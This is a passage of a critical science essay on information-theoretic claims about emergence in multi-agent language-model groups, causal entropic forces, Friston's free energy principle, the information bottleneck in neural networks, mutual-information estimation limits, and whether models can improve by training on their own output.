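Riedl randomly varied the instructions. Some groups got only the rules, some got a persona for each agent, and others got both personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The analysis separated redundancy, the same information available from each agent alone, from synergy, the information available only from the agents in combination. The exclusive-or rule is an example of pure synergy.

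Riedl also compared the results with shuffled data. Shuffling the agents' identities removes any stable roles, while shifting their guesses in time breaks the coordination between them but keeps each agent's own habits. If a measure is just as high after shuffling, it is not evidence of the structure that the shuffling removed. This is a much stricter test than reporting a value above zero bits, because finite data can produce one even when there is no relationship.

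*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that groups with only the rules showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a group needs both a shared goal and different roles. The evidence that the interaction predicts success is moderate. It is weaker than the evidence about the instructions because Riedl assigned the instructions at random but could only observe how much synergy each group developed.

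The same summary makes the stronger claim that the instruction to think about others moves a group from a "chaotic regime" into a "deep basin of attraction". These terms have precise meanings in physics. To show a basin of attraction, a researcher would have to disturb the groups and find that they return to the same behaviour. Comparing three sets of instructions cannot show this.

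## One principle for all behaviour: causal entropic forces and free energy

Some theories use the language of physics to derive behaviour in general from a single quantity. According to the theory of causal entropic forces, intelligent systems move towards whatever keeps the most futures open. According to the free energy principle, anything that persists behaves as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. Both theories use genuine formulas from information theory and statistics, but neither formula explains a system's behaviour without a detailed model of that system.

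### A force towards open futures

In physics, an entropic force arises because random motion tends to carry a system into conditions that it can realise in many ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have far more coiled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version based on the future:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

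S_c is the entropy of the paths a system might follow from state X over the next τ seconds, and T_c sets the strength of the force. The gradient, ∇, points in the direction in which S_c rises fastest, so the force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle moved to the middle of its box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. In a "tool use" puzzle, a disk too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disk into it and freed a third disk. In a "social cooperation" puzzle, two disks pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that causal entropic forces might be the basis of a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Gizmodo's *How Skynet might emerge from simple physics* presented the idea as a recipe for AI and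 an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the work in *The New Yorker*. The science writer Philip Ball first defended it, but conceded in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that Marcus and Davis had mainly been attacking the promotional claims for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up.

Wissner-Gross and Freer report that they chose the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They also placed the two disks so that one would lose the string unless they coordinated their timing. Freeing the trapped object would obviously open up new possible futures, so the puzzle's layout largely determined the goal.

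Unlike the pull of a rubber band, the force also depends on forecasting, because the simulation had to sample possible futures to calculate the force's direction. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might do this with a learned model of their world, which would make the force a rule for planning. Keeping options open is often a good rule, but a chess player who always followed it would avoid delivering checkmate, because it ends the game.

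Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, pointed out that if the noise is equally strong everywhere, path entropy is the same from every starting point and the force is zero. For example, a walker who tosses a fair coin before each step has 10 bits of path entropy over ten steps, wherever the walk begins. Kappen argued that the paper's simulations had noise of this kind, and that their elastic walls made no difference. Hidden variables might produce a force in the two puzzles, but not in the box or pole simulations. A relative entropy could also produce a force, but it would need a reference rule of motion, which the paper did not specify.

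A later paper, *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), treats the principle as an assumption about what observers don't know of an agent's future path. This assumption is easier to defend than the claim that a new physical force exists, and researchers can compare its predictions with how animals move.

### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain. It starts from variational inference, a standard method in statistics and machine learning.

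Suppose an organism observes b and wants to know its hidden cause, y. The surprise of the observation is −log p(b). Calculating it means adding up the probability of b under every possible cause, which is usually impractical. The organism can instead pick a belief q(y) and calculate its variational free energy:

F = E_q[−log p(y, b)] − H(q)

Because p(y, b) = p(b) p(y|b), this equals

F = −log p(b) + D(q‖p(y|b))

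The KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The two are equal when q is the correct belief given the observation. An organism can therefore improve its belief by reducing F, without calculating the surprise.

For example, suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The chance of a wet pavement is 26%, so seeing one has a surprise of 1.94 bits. Someone who sees it and gives rain a 50% chance has a free energy of 2.06 bits. Raising that estimate to the correct 69% lowers the free energy to 1.94 bits.

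Friston's free energy takes its name from physics, where free energy is also an average energy minus an entropy term, but his "energy" is a negative log probability. Spector and Graham (2022) point out that free energy is useful in physics because physicists have defined large-scale variables, such as temperature, and the small-scale variables beneath them. Friston's principle leaves both kinds undefined.

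An organism can also lower its free energy by acting, which Friston calls active inference. The expectations in the organism's model then serve as its goals. For example, if the model assigns a high probability to a body temperature of 37°C, moving into the shade on a hot day makes the organism's next observations less surprising.

Critics asked why such a creature wouldn't stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that a dark room would surprise a creature that expects food and light. This answers the objection, but it means the creature's particular expectations explain what it does, since a creature that expected darkness would minimise the same quantity by staying in the dark room.

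### From a statistical method to everything that persists

So far the organism has had a model of the world. In "Life as we know it" (2013), Friston argued that anything with a suitable boundary will behave as if it had one. He called the boundary a Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had introduced for networks of variables. The states b form a blanket between internal states μ and external states η if

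p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Someone who knows the blanket's state, b, learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. In a chain X → Y → Z, Y is a blanket between X and Z. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. In a bacterium, he treats the cell surface as sensory and the filaments beneath it as active.

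Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, summarise the argument. They assume that the system has settled into a steady state, in which the long-run probability p(x) of each state x no longer changes. Its motion, apart from random noise, then follows

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −log p(x)

The Γ term moves the system towards more probable states, and the Q term makes it circulate among equally probable ones.

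Each blanket state also has an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat each average internal state as a belief about the external states. Since the motion tends to reduce −log p, the internal states look as if they are updating those beliefs. The researchers conclude that any "thing" at a steady state can be construed as performing "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference".

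"Surprise" originally meant how badly an observation fitted an organism's model. Now the "model" is the system's own long-run distribution, so a state is surprising if the system rarely visits it. Being on a riverbed is therefore unsurprising for a pebble that spends nearly all its time there, but this follows from the definition and is no evidence that the pebble represents the river.

### One change, two distances

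Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) develops this argument using information geometry. It applies the Fisher information metric, which measures distance between probability distributions, both to distributions over the system's physical states and to the beliefs that those states supposedly encode.

Suppose the concentration of a chemical in a cell follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. If the average shifts by 1 unit, the physical distance is 1/2. Suppose also that each average concentration corresponds to a belief about the temperature outside, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that each extra unit raises the expected temperature by 3 degrees. The same shift is then a distance of 3 in the space of beliefs.

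This gives the theory a precise way to describe a small physical change as a large change in belief. But the geometry can't show that the cell has beliefs, because it measures them only after a theorist has assigned them. The height of mercury in a thermometer also corresponds to a distribution over temperatures, so a change in height can likewise be measured both as a physical distance and as a distance between distributions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that many linear systems have a suitable mapping between internal and external states whether or not a Markov blanket separates them.

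### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked the 2013 argument step by step. They found that Friston's publications defined the blanket in two ways. One requires the inside and outside to influence each other only through the boundary, and the other is the statistical independence given above.

Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other. In one of their counterexamples, which has four variables, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other, yet their correlation is about 0.15 after accounting for the boundary's current state. This correlation remains because the boundary's earlier states affected both sides, and its current state doesn't fully record them. Those earlier states act as a common cause, like the football results that led two strangers to make the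 same posts.

They also found counterexamples to the "free energy lemma", which states that the internal states always encode some belief and that their motion reduces its free energy. Even when such a belief exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. The 2013 proof is wrong to conclude that the gap between the two beliefs is zero because its gradient is zero, since any constant gap has zero gradient.

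Newer versions of the theory attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the blanket's state can then calculate the belief without looking inside. By the data processing inequality, the actual internal states can carry no more information about this belief than the blanket does, so it is unclear why we should say they hold it.

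Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They said the principle covers only systems that meet both blanket conditions, and they added restrictions on the circulating flows. They also argued that the size of the gap doesn't matter if it is constant, because the system then moves the same way. They admitted that nothing guarantees a constant gap and that the interpretation as inference holds only on average.

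This defence preserves the mathematics by narrowing the claim. Friston and colleagues say the principle means only that we can always read self-organising systems as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that these systems minimise variational free energy. Many people understand the theory as the much stronger claim that living things survive by minimising surprise.

### When averages mislead

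To find out how many systems meet the narrower conditions, Aguilera and colleagues studied weakly connected linear systems, the simplest kind that can show the required behaviour. The conditions held only for a very small range of parameters. In particular, the organism and its environment had to affect each other symmetrically, but living things depend on asymmetries, such as those that control what enters and leaves a cell.

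They found a second problem even in systems that qualify. The theory calculates the average motion at a given blanket state, but this can differ from how the average state moves. Take an external quantity y and a blanket quantity b, with equal noise acting on both:

dy/dt = −y + 0.1b + noise
db/dt = −b + 0.1y + noise

When b is 10, the average value of y is 1, and the average motion of y is −1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0. But b is falling towards zero, on average by about 10 per unit of time. The average y for a given b is always a tenth of b, so it falls by about 1 per unit of time as b falls. The average motion leaves this out because it is calculated with b fixed at 10. A theory that uses only the average motion would predict that the average state is not changing.

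Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises evolutionary fitness on average. Even if that claim is true, it is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's history.

Defenders of the principle accepted much of the critics' mathematics. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) called the derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the version based on states is unsuitable for some simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. If it were proved, the conjecture would directly address the complaint about history. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledged an ambiguity in the equations but argued that the critics had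 misread how surprise and free energy relate at their minima.

### Blankets as tools and as boundaries

Even a flawless derivation wouldn't settle what a Markov blanket is. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for analysing a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can justify few philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could justify more, but they need strong assumptions that don't follow from the mathematics.

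Pearl's burglar alarm example shows the difference between a Markov blanket and a physical boundary. Either a burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm, which may lead a neighbour to phone. In this network, the blanket of "burglary" consists of the alarm and the earthquake. This tells a statistician which variables to measure, but an earthquake is not part of a burglary's physical boundary. The blanket also depends on which variables the model includes, so adding a dog that barks at burglars would change the blanket even though the burglary stayed the same.

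Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from a modelling tool, but they think a sharp distinction between the two uses hides a continuum. This is reasonable for a cell membrane, which is both a useful place to divide a model and an obvious physical barrier. But biologists know about the barrier from studying membranes, and someone still has to show that it makes the inside and outside statistically independent.

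Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested this requirement on simulated chemical spots that feed, compete, divide and die. Pearson compared the concentration in each spot's core with the concentration in a ring just outside it, in 96,315 observations. The proposed blanket was the net flow of two chemicals across the boundary. If the blanket worked, the mutual information between inside and outside should have dropped to about zero once the flow was known, but it rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

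The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow makes the two sides statistically dependent, just as knowing the output of the exclusive-or rule makes its two inputs dependent. Using the concentration at the boundary instead of the flow lowered the mutual information only to 0.061 nats.

Pearson did find a blanket that worked, a band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius. But any medium with short-range interactions would produce such a band, and Pearson says the band is not evidence of inference. The test used simple averages for the inside and outside, so a different division of the system might pass. Researchers who keep changing the division until one passes, however, are using what Vicente Raja and colleagues called the "Markov blanket trick" in 2021.

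### Can anything count against it?

Friston's more general reply to tests like this is that the free energy principle cannot be falsified. He said so in a 2018 interview, where he compared it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. On this view, the principle is a mathematical framework, and only models built within it can be right or wrong.

The comparison with Hamilton's principle is partly fair, because that principle predicts nothing about a pendulum until a physicist supplies formulas for its energy, which can then be tested against the pendulum's swing. Friston and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise" that becomes more interesting once someone writes down a model.

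However, if no observation can count against a framework, no observation can support it either. A successful model of eye movements is evidence about eye movements, but it does not show that cells, companies or AI systems perform inference. The derivation also has conditions, including a steady state and a Markov blanket. If a real system does not meet them, the theorem does not apply to it, even if the theorem is correct. Pearson's spots, for example, did not meet the Markov blanket condition with the blanket he proposed.

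### Culture, institutions and AI

Researchers have nevertheless extended the principle well beyond biology. *From Physics to Sentience* (2024), which evaluates the theory's claims, cites a free energy proposal for how culture accumulates. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the principle to product design.

Some of these extensions contain useful hypotheses. In 2020, Samuel Veissière and colleagues proposed that people absorb cultural norms by learning what others expect of them. Psychologists can test this by changing what people believe others expect, and the result won't depend on whether societies have Markov blankets.

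The conditions are especially hard to meet for an institution. A company's employees go home, read the news and talk to customers, so its official communications don't separate it from the outside world. Adding every employee's senses to the blanket would put the employees' whole lives inside the boundary, not just the company. Many companies also grow, merge or collapse before they reach anything like a steady state. The claim that a company minimises free energy may mean that it tries to avoid surprises, which we could say without the formula.

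*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses these tools more cautiously. It rejects the claim that any system with a Markov blanket is alive or an agent. It treats blankets and active inference as ways of redescribing a system, and argues that the system's agency has to be explained by how it is organised.

Engineers can build a system to minimise free energy, which avoids the problem of proving that it does. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to machines that act in the physical world. The designer specifies what the machine expects, and those expectations serve as its goals. For example, a robot that expects a charged battery will look for a charger. The principle does not ensure that the designer chose good expectations, or that a machine trained in some other way has safe ones.

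VERSES, a company where Friston is chief scientist, reported in 2025 that its AXIOM program could learn simple video games within 10,000 steps. AXIOM has a built-in assumption that a scene consists of objects that move and interact in simple ways. This probably explains much of how quickly it learns, and a programmer could test that by removing only that assumption.

### Models that make predictions

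Biehl and colleagues say that their critique does not affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues also note that active inference models don't entirely depend on the disputed mathematics, though they owe much of their prestige to it. Support for such models has to come from how well they predict behaviour.

A typical model scores each possible plan by its expected free energy:

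G = −E[log p(o)] − I(s; o)

Here p(o) is high for outcomes o that the agent prefers, and I(s; o) is how much the agent expects to learn about a hidden state s from the outcome. The agent favours plans with a low G, so it values both getting what it wants and learning about its surroundings.

Suppose a rat knows that food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm of a maze, and that a cue nearby shows which. Looking at the cue gives the rat one bit of information, which lowers G. The model predicts that the rat will check the cue first, and stop checking once it knows where the food is. But a planner that maximises only food would often do the same, because the cue helps it find the food. A better test would offer the rat information that can't help it get food. This version of active inference predicts that the rat will give up a little food for that information, while the planner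 that maximises only food will not.

In 2023, Takuya Isomura and colleagues put a specific model based on free energy to a demanding test, using rat neurons grown in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, and some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal or the other. The model predicted how the connections between neurons would change as they learned. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning as the model predicted. The paper's title calls this an "experimental validation of the free-energy principle". The results are good evidence for that model of how these neurons learn, but the principle itself would have been equally compatible with neurons that learned nothing.

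## Neural networks: measuring information between layers

Artificial neural networks should be ideal for measuring information because researchers can record every number in them, whereas biologists can record only part of what happens in a dish of living neurons. In 2017, two researchers in Jerusalem reported that networks first fit their training data and then compress it, and that this compression helps explain why networks do well on new data. Critics soon found that the measured compression depended on how coarsely the researchers rounded the numbers.

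### The bottleneck objective

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, to the sum. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the data, called epochs.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise data. Given an input X and something to predict, Y, it looks for the summary T that minimises

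I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term penalises detail about the input, and the second rewards detail about Y. If X is a playing card and Y is its colour, keeping the whole card scores 5.7 − β, keeping the suit scores 2 − β, and keeping only the colour scores 1 − β. The lowest score is best, so the colour alone is the best summary whenever β is above 1.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated each layer of a network as a summary, T, of the input, X, used to predict the output, Y. They argued that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on examples outside the training data. Their argument uses a bound on the error in estimating I(T;Y), the information the layer carries about the output, from n examples. The bound grows in proportion to 2^I(X;T)/√n, so each extra bit the layer keeps about the input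 quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. This shows that a network needs compression to get a good guarantee from this bound, but a network without the guarantee may still generalise well.

### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, and the network had to sort the 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

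To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with the number of its bin. A given input always produces the same output in a trained network, so H(T|X) is zero and the mutual information between the input and the binned layer equals the binned layer's entropy. The measurement therefore depends on how many different combinations of bins the 4,096 inputs land in and how evenly the inputs are spread across those combinations.

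Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training 50 times from random starting weights. In the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the correct class. Over the following thousands of epochs, the layers lost information about the input, which is called compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates each adjustment from a random batch of examples. They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere.

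One of their own results did not fit this explanation well. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the correct class, and they blamed most of the resulting overfitting on compression.

### Why the true value doesn't change

Without the bins, the measurements would have barely changed during training. The tanh curve always rises, so two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same outputs in a layer. Each of the 4,096 inputs can therefore still be identified from the layer's outputs, which carry log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input throughout training. If the input is continuous, the mutual information is generally infinite, because an exact real number can hold unlimited detail. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural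 Networks*, and the curves flattened out at 12 bits.

Two tiny networks show how much the bins matter:

Network A: hidden = x, output = hidden
Network B: hidden = x/10, output = 10 × hidden

Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bins are 0.1 wide. The hidden unit's value in A spreads over ten bins, so it appears to carry 3.3 bits about x. In B it always falls in the first bin, so it appears to carry none. Yet both networks reproduce x exactly, so they must generalise equally well. B's binned output carries 3.3 bits about x that its binned hidden unit lacks, but this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the network calculates its output from the exact hidden value, not the binned one.

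Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged that mutual information reveals little about a deterministic function, and they suggested adding a little noise to fix this. But their trained networks contained no noise. An analyst who adds it has to choose how much, and the measured mutual information depends on that choice.

### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the 2017 result and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training and never compressed it. The researchers found the same difference in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using another estimation method.

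The behaviour of a single tanh unit explains most of this. Its weight is small at first, so its outputs stay near the middle of the range. As training increases the weight, most outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins. The measured information then drops towards 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. When Saxe and colleagues used narrower bins near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same kind of network.

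They also tested the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed about as much when each adjustment used all the training data, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Some tanh networks compressed while overfitting, and some networks generalised well without compressing. These results would count against the theory even if the binned figure were a good measure of complexity.

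The original intuition was partly right. In a task with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, a network lost information about the useless inputs. But it did so while learning from the useful ones, and its total information about the input still rose.

### Real noise and clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding a small random number to every hidden unit's output, both in training and in use. This makes each layer a noisy channel to which the data processing inequality applies.

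Compression did occur in a noisy tanh network, because inputs of the same class clustered so closely that the noise made them indistinguishable. A layer that keeps four equally likely inputs apart carries 2 bits about which one it received, but only 0.81 bits if three of them merge. The binned entropy from the earlier experiments tracked the same clustering, so the 2017 plots showed a real change in the network but mislabelled it.

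Goldfeld and colleagues then prevented tight clusters by constraining the weights. Compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. A difference of one percentage point on a toy task is weak evidence that compression does harm, but the result is a counterexample to the claim that good generalisation requires compression. They also corrected Saxe and colleagues on one point by constructing a small network that compressed with a variant of ReLU.

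### The replies

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the argument that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied online that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Another team then analysed the disputed ReLU example with a new estimator and found compression.

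Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only 256 values. Because this rounding was part of how the network worked, they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Binning therefore doesn't fully explain the original finding, but the finding doesn't hold for all networks and layers. Larger layers lost no information even with the rounding, since ten such units have 2⁸⁰ possible states, more than enough to keep 4,096 inputs distinct.

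Lorenzen and colleagues list six studies that found compression, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the six that did not find compression, with Alex Alemi. His dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes both that study and the 2017 paper.

### How much a sample can guarantee

The 2017 experiment at least had no sampling problem, because the researchers could run all 4,096 possible inputs. Researchers can't run every possible photograph or sentence, so they have to estimate mutual information from a sample.

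McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any such estimate can guarantee. They considered methods that use N samples to calculate a lower bound on mutual information, and that are right at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. Such a method will almost never return a bound above

2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, this is about 33 nats, or 47 bits. A stricter limit of ln N, about 14 nats for a million samples, applies to the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which underlies a popular neural-network estimator. It also applies to any method where the joint distribution of X and Y is known but their separate distributions must be estimated from samples.

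You can't tell from a sample how many possible values it missed. If someone draws a million times from 100 trillion equally likely values, there is about a 99.5% chance that no value comes up twice. A much larger set of values would give the same result, so the sample can't be used to prove that the entropy is above ln 10¹⁴, or about 32 nats. The same limit applies to mutual information, because it can't exceed entropy, and any guaranteed minimum for it would also be a guaranteed minimum for entropy. The required sample size grows exponentially with that minimum, and guaranteeing 100 nats would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ draws.

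The theorem limits how much mutual information can be proved from a sample, but the true amount may be larger. McAllester and Stratos demonstrated this with artificial data whose true mutual information was 106 nats. Contrastive predictive coding, a widely used method, gave 4.85 nats, the maximum it can give with 128 samples at a time (ln 128). They got 104 nats by training one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average surprise from the first's. This method has no guarantee, because a poor model of X without Y would inflate the estimate.

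They also applied it to pairs of related news articles and got 120 bits. When they shuffled the articles so that the pairs were unrelated, they got −2.4 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure is an error, but it is small compared with 120 bits.

A paper that reports hundreds of bits between two layers must rely on assumptions about the distribution or on an estimator without a guarantee. Either can be reasonable if the paper explains it and shows that the estimate falls to about zero on shuffled data. A small estimate can also be misleading, because some estimators have an upper limit. With batches of 128, contrastive predictive coding can't give an estimate above 7 bits, so two layers that share 10 bits would look the same as two that share 100.

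### "Wait" and "Hmm"

Researchers now make similar measurements inside language models. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As each model worked on a maths problem, they compared its internal state at every token with its internal state when it read the correct answer. The score from this comparison jumped at a few tokens, often words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Qian and colleagues call these jumps mutual information peaks.

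Their estimator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which tests whether items that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another. It is a legitimate test of dependence, but its scores are not in bits or nats, and they depend on how the researcher defines similarity. Average scores ranged from 0.06 for a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to 4.04 for a 32-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model surely didn't contain 67 times as much information about the answers.

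Qian and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on a model's chance of error, both of which fall as its internal states carry more information about the answer. These theorems use Shannon's mutual information, so they can't be applied directly to the experiment's scores. They also count only the information each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas the experiment scores each state separately. A state with a peak score would add nothing to the theorems' total if it only repeated information from earlier states.

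A deeper problem, also seen in the tanh networks, is that a model's internal states may contain all the information about the answer, in Shannon's sense, before the model has written a word. A maths problem determines its answer, so this is true whenever different problems leave different internal states. Reasoning changes how easily the model can use that information, and capturing this change requires a measure designed for observers with limited abilities, such as the one Pimentel and Cotterell propose.

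The definition of a peak is also loose. A peak is any score more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, which is a standard rule for spotting outliers. About 0.35% of the values in a normal distribution would meet it. Peaks made up 4.8% of the tokens in one model but only 0.5% in another, which is not much more than a normal distribution would give.

Qian and colleagues included useful controls. The peaks were weaker in the models from which the reasoning models were developed. Preventing a model from writing the peak words made its answers much worse, while banning the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. This is good evidence that the words matter, but banning equally common words would be a stricter test, because the model might seldom have used the random tokens anyway. To test whether the peaks concern the answer, researchers could pair each solution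 with the answer to a different problem. If "Wait" still produced a peak, the score would reflect something about the word itself.

The practical results don't depend on the information measure either. Qian and colleagues improved one model's score on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, by running some internal states through the same layer twice. The relative gain was 20%, which would take a model from 30% accuracy to 36%. Calculating the peaks requires the correct answer, so the method instead responds whenever the model writes a word from a list the researchers compiled in advance.

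## Self-improvement: the argument that a model cannot create information

Developers can train new language models on solutions to problems that existing models have written. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could start an intelligence explosion, because each improvement would help to produce the next. Training models on their own output looks like an easy way to begin. The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn this way without new evidence, since a model's output can't contain more information about the world than the model does. Some critics conclude that this kind of self-improvement is impossible, but a model can become far more capable without exceeding that limit.

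### A chain of models

Let X be whatever we want a model to know about the world. The first model, Z₁, generates some text, D₁, and a developer trains a second model, Z₂, on that text alone:

X → Z₁ → D₁ → Z₂

The data processing inequality then gives I(X;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁), and the same holds for every later generation, so information about the world can't increase. Random choices during training or sampling don't change this, because they are independent of X.

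In practice it tends to shrink. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 of the words a model writes. A sample of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, a successor that copied the sample's frequencies exactly would never use it, and neither would any model trained on the successor's output. This kind of loss over generations is known as model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024.

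### What Zenil proved and withdrew

Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, turned this reasoning into a set of theorems. In the original January version, each training set contains a share α of real data, and the previous model's output makes up the rest. An ideal learner would then follow the rule

Q_{t+1} = αP + (1 − α)Q_t

where P is the true distribution and Q_t is the model's distribution after t rounds. If α stays at any fixed value above zero, the model converges on P. If α is zero, Zenil argued, finite samples make the model less and less diverse, and the data processing inequality prevents it from recovering what it has lost.

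A blog post presented Zenil's paper under the headline "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* sets this headline beside Zenil's statement: "The results do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse." His theorems covered only loops in which the share of outside data falls to zero. He exempted systems that work under fixed rules or independent checks.

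Even the narrower claim was too strong, and a later version corrects it. Suppose real data make up 1/2 of the first training set, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third, and so on towards zero. Under the ideal rule, the fraction of the original error that remains is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which falls to 1/100 after 99 rounds. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error never goes away. The cumulative influence of the real data therefore matters more than their eventual share.

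Zenil also withdrew a claim that a system could escape the data processing inequality by favouring short programs as explanations. This preference may help a learner guess the right explanation from little data, but it provides no new evidence.

The later version separates recursive self-training, in which a model learns to reproduce its predecessor's output, from recursive self-improvement, which requires some test of whether the new model is better. In one experiment, programs had to identify 48 hidden rules that generate binary sequences, starting with eight digits of each sequence. Programs that added their own predictions to the evidence for 14 rounds then predicted later digits with 54% accuracy. When each round instead revealed one true digit at a random position, accuracy reached 99%. Both groups agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so that agreement did not show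 whether their predictions were correct.

Zenil says in the titles of both versions that the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", but in the later version defines this as building and testing explicit hypotheses, and accepts that a neural network could do it. A language model that writes and runs programs arguably does it already.

### What X has to be

Another problem with Zenil's proof is that it treats P, the start of the chain, as fixed. A fixed quantity has no entropy, so its mutual information with any model is zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

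We can repair this by treating the real world as one of many possible worlds, each with its own probability. This works well for questions such as which of two drugs is more effective, but not for chess or mathematics, where the rules or axioms already settle the answer.

### Where the chain opens

Even when X is a fact about the world, real training rarely forms a closed chain. Developers usually keep their original data, so a new model can learn from it again. The new model is then limited by the information in that data, which may be much more than the first model extracted. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues that model collapse results don't apply to real training, because developers never discard all their real data and train only on random model output.

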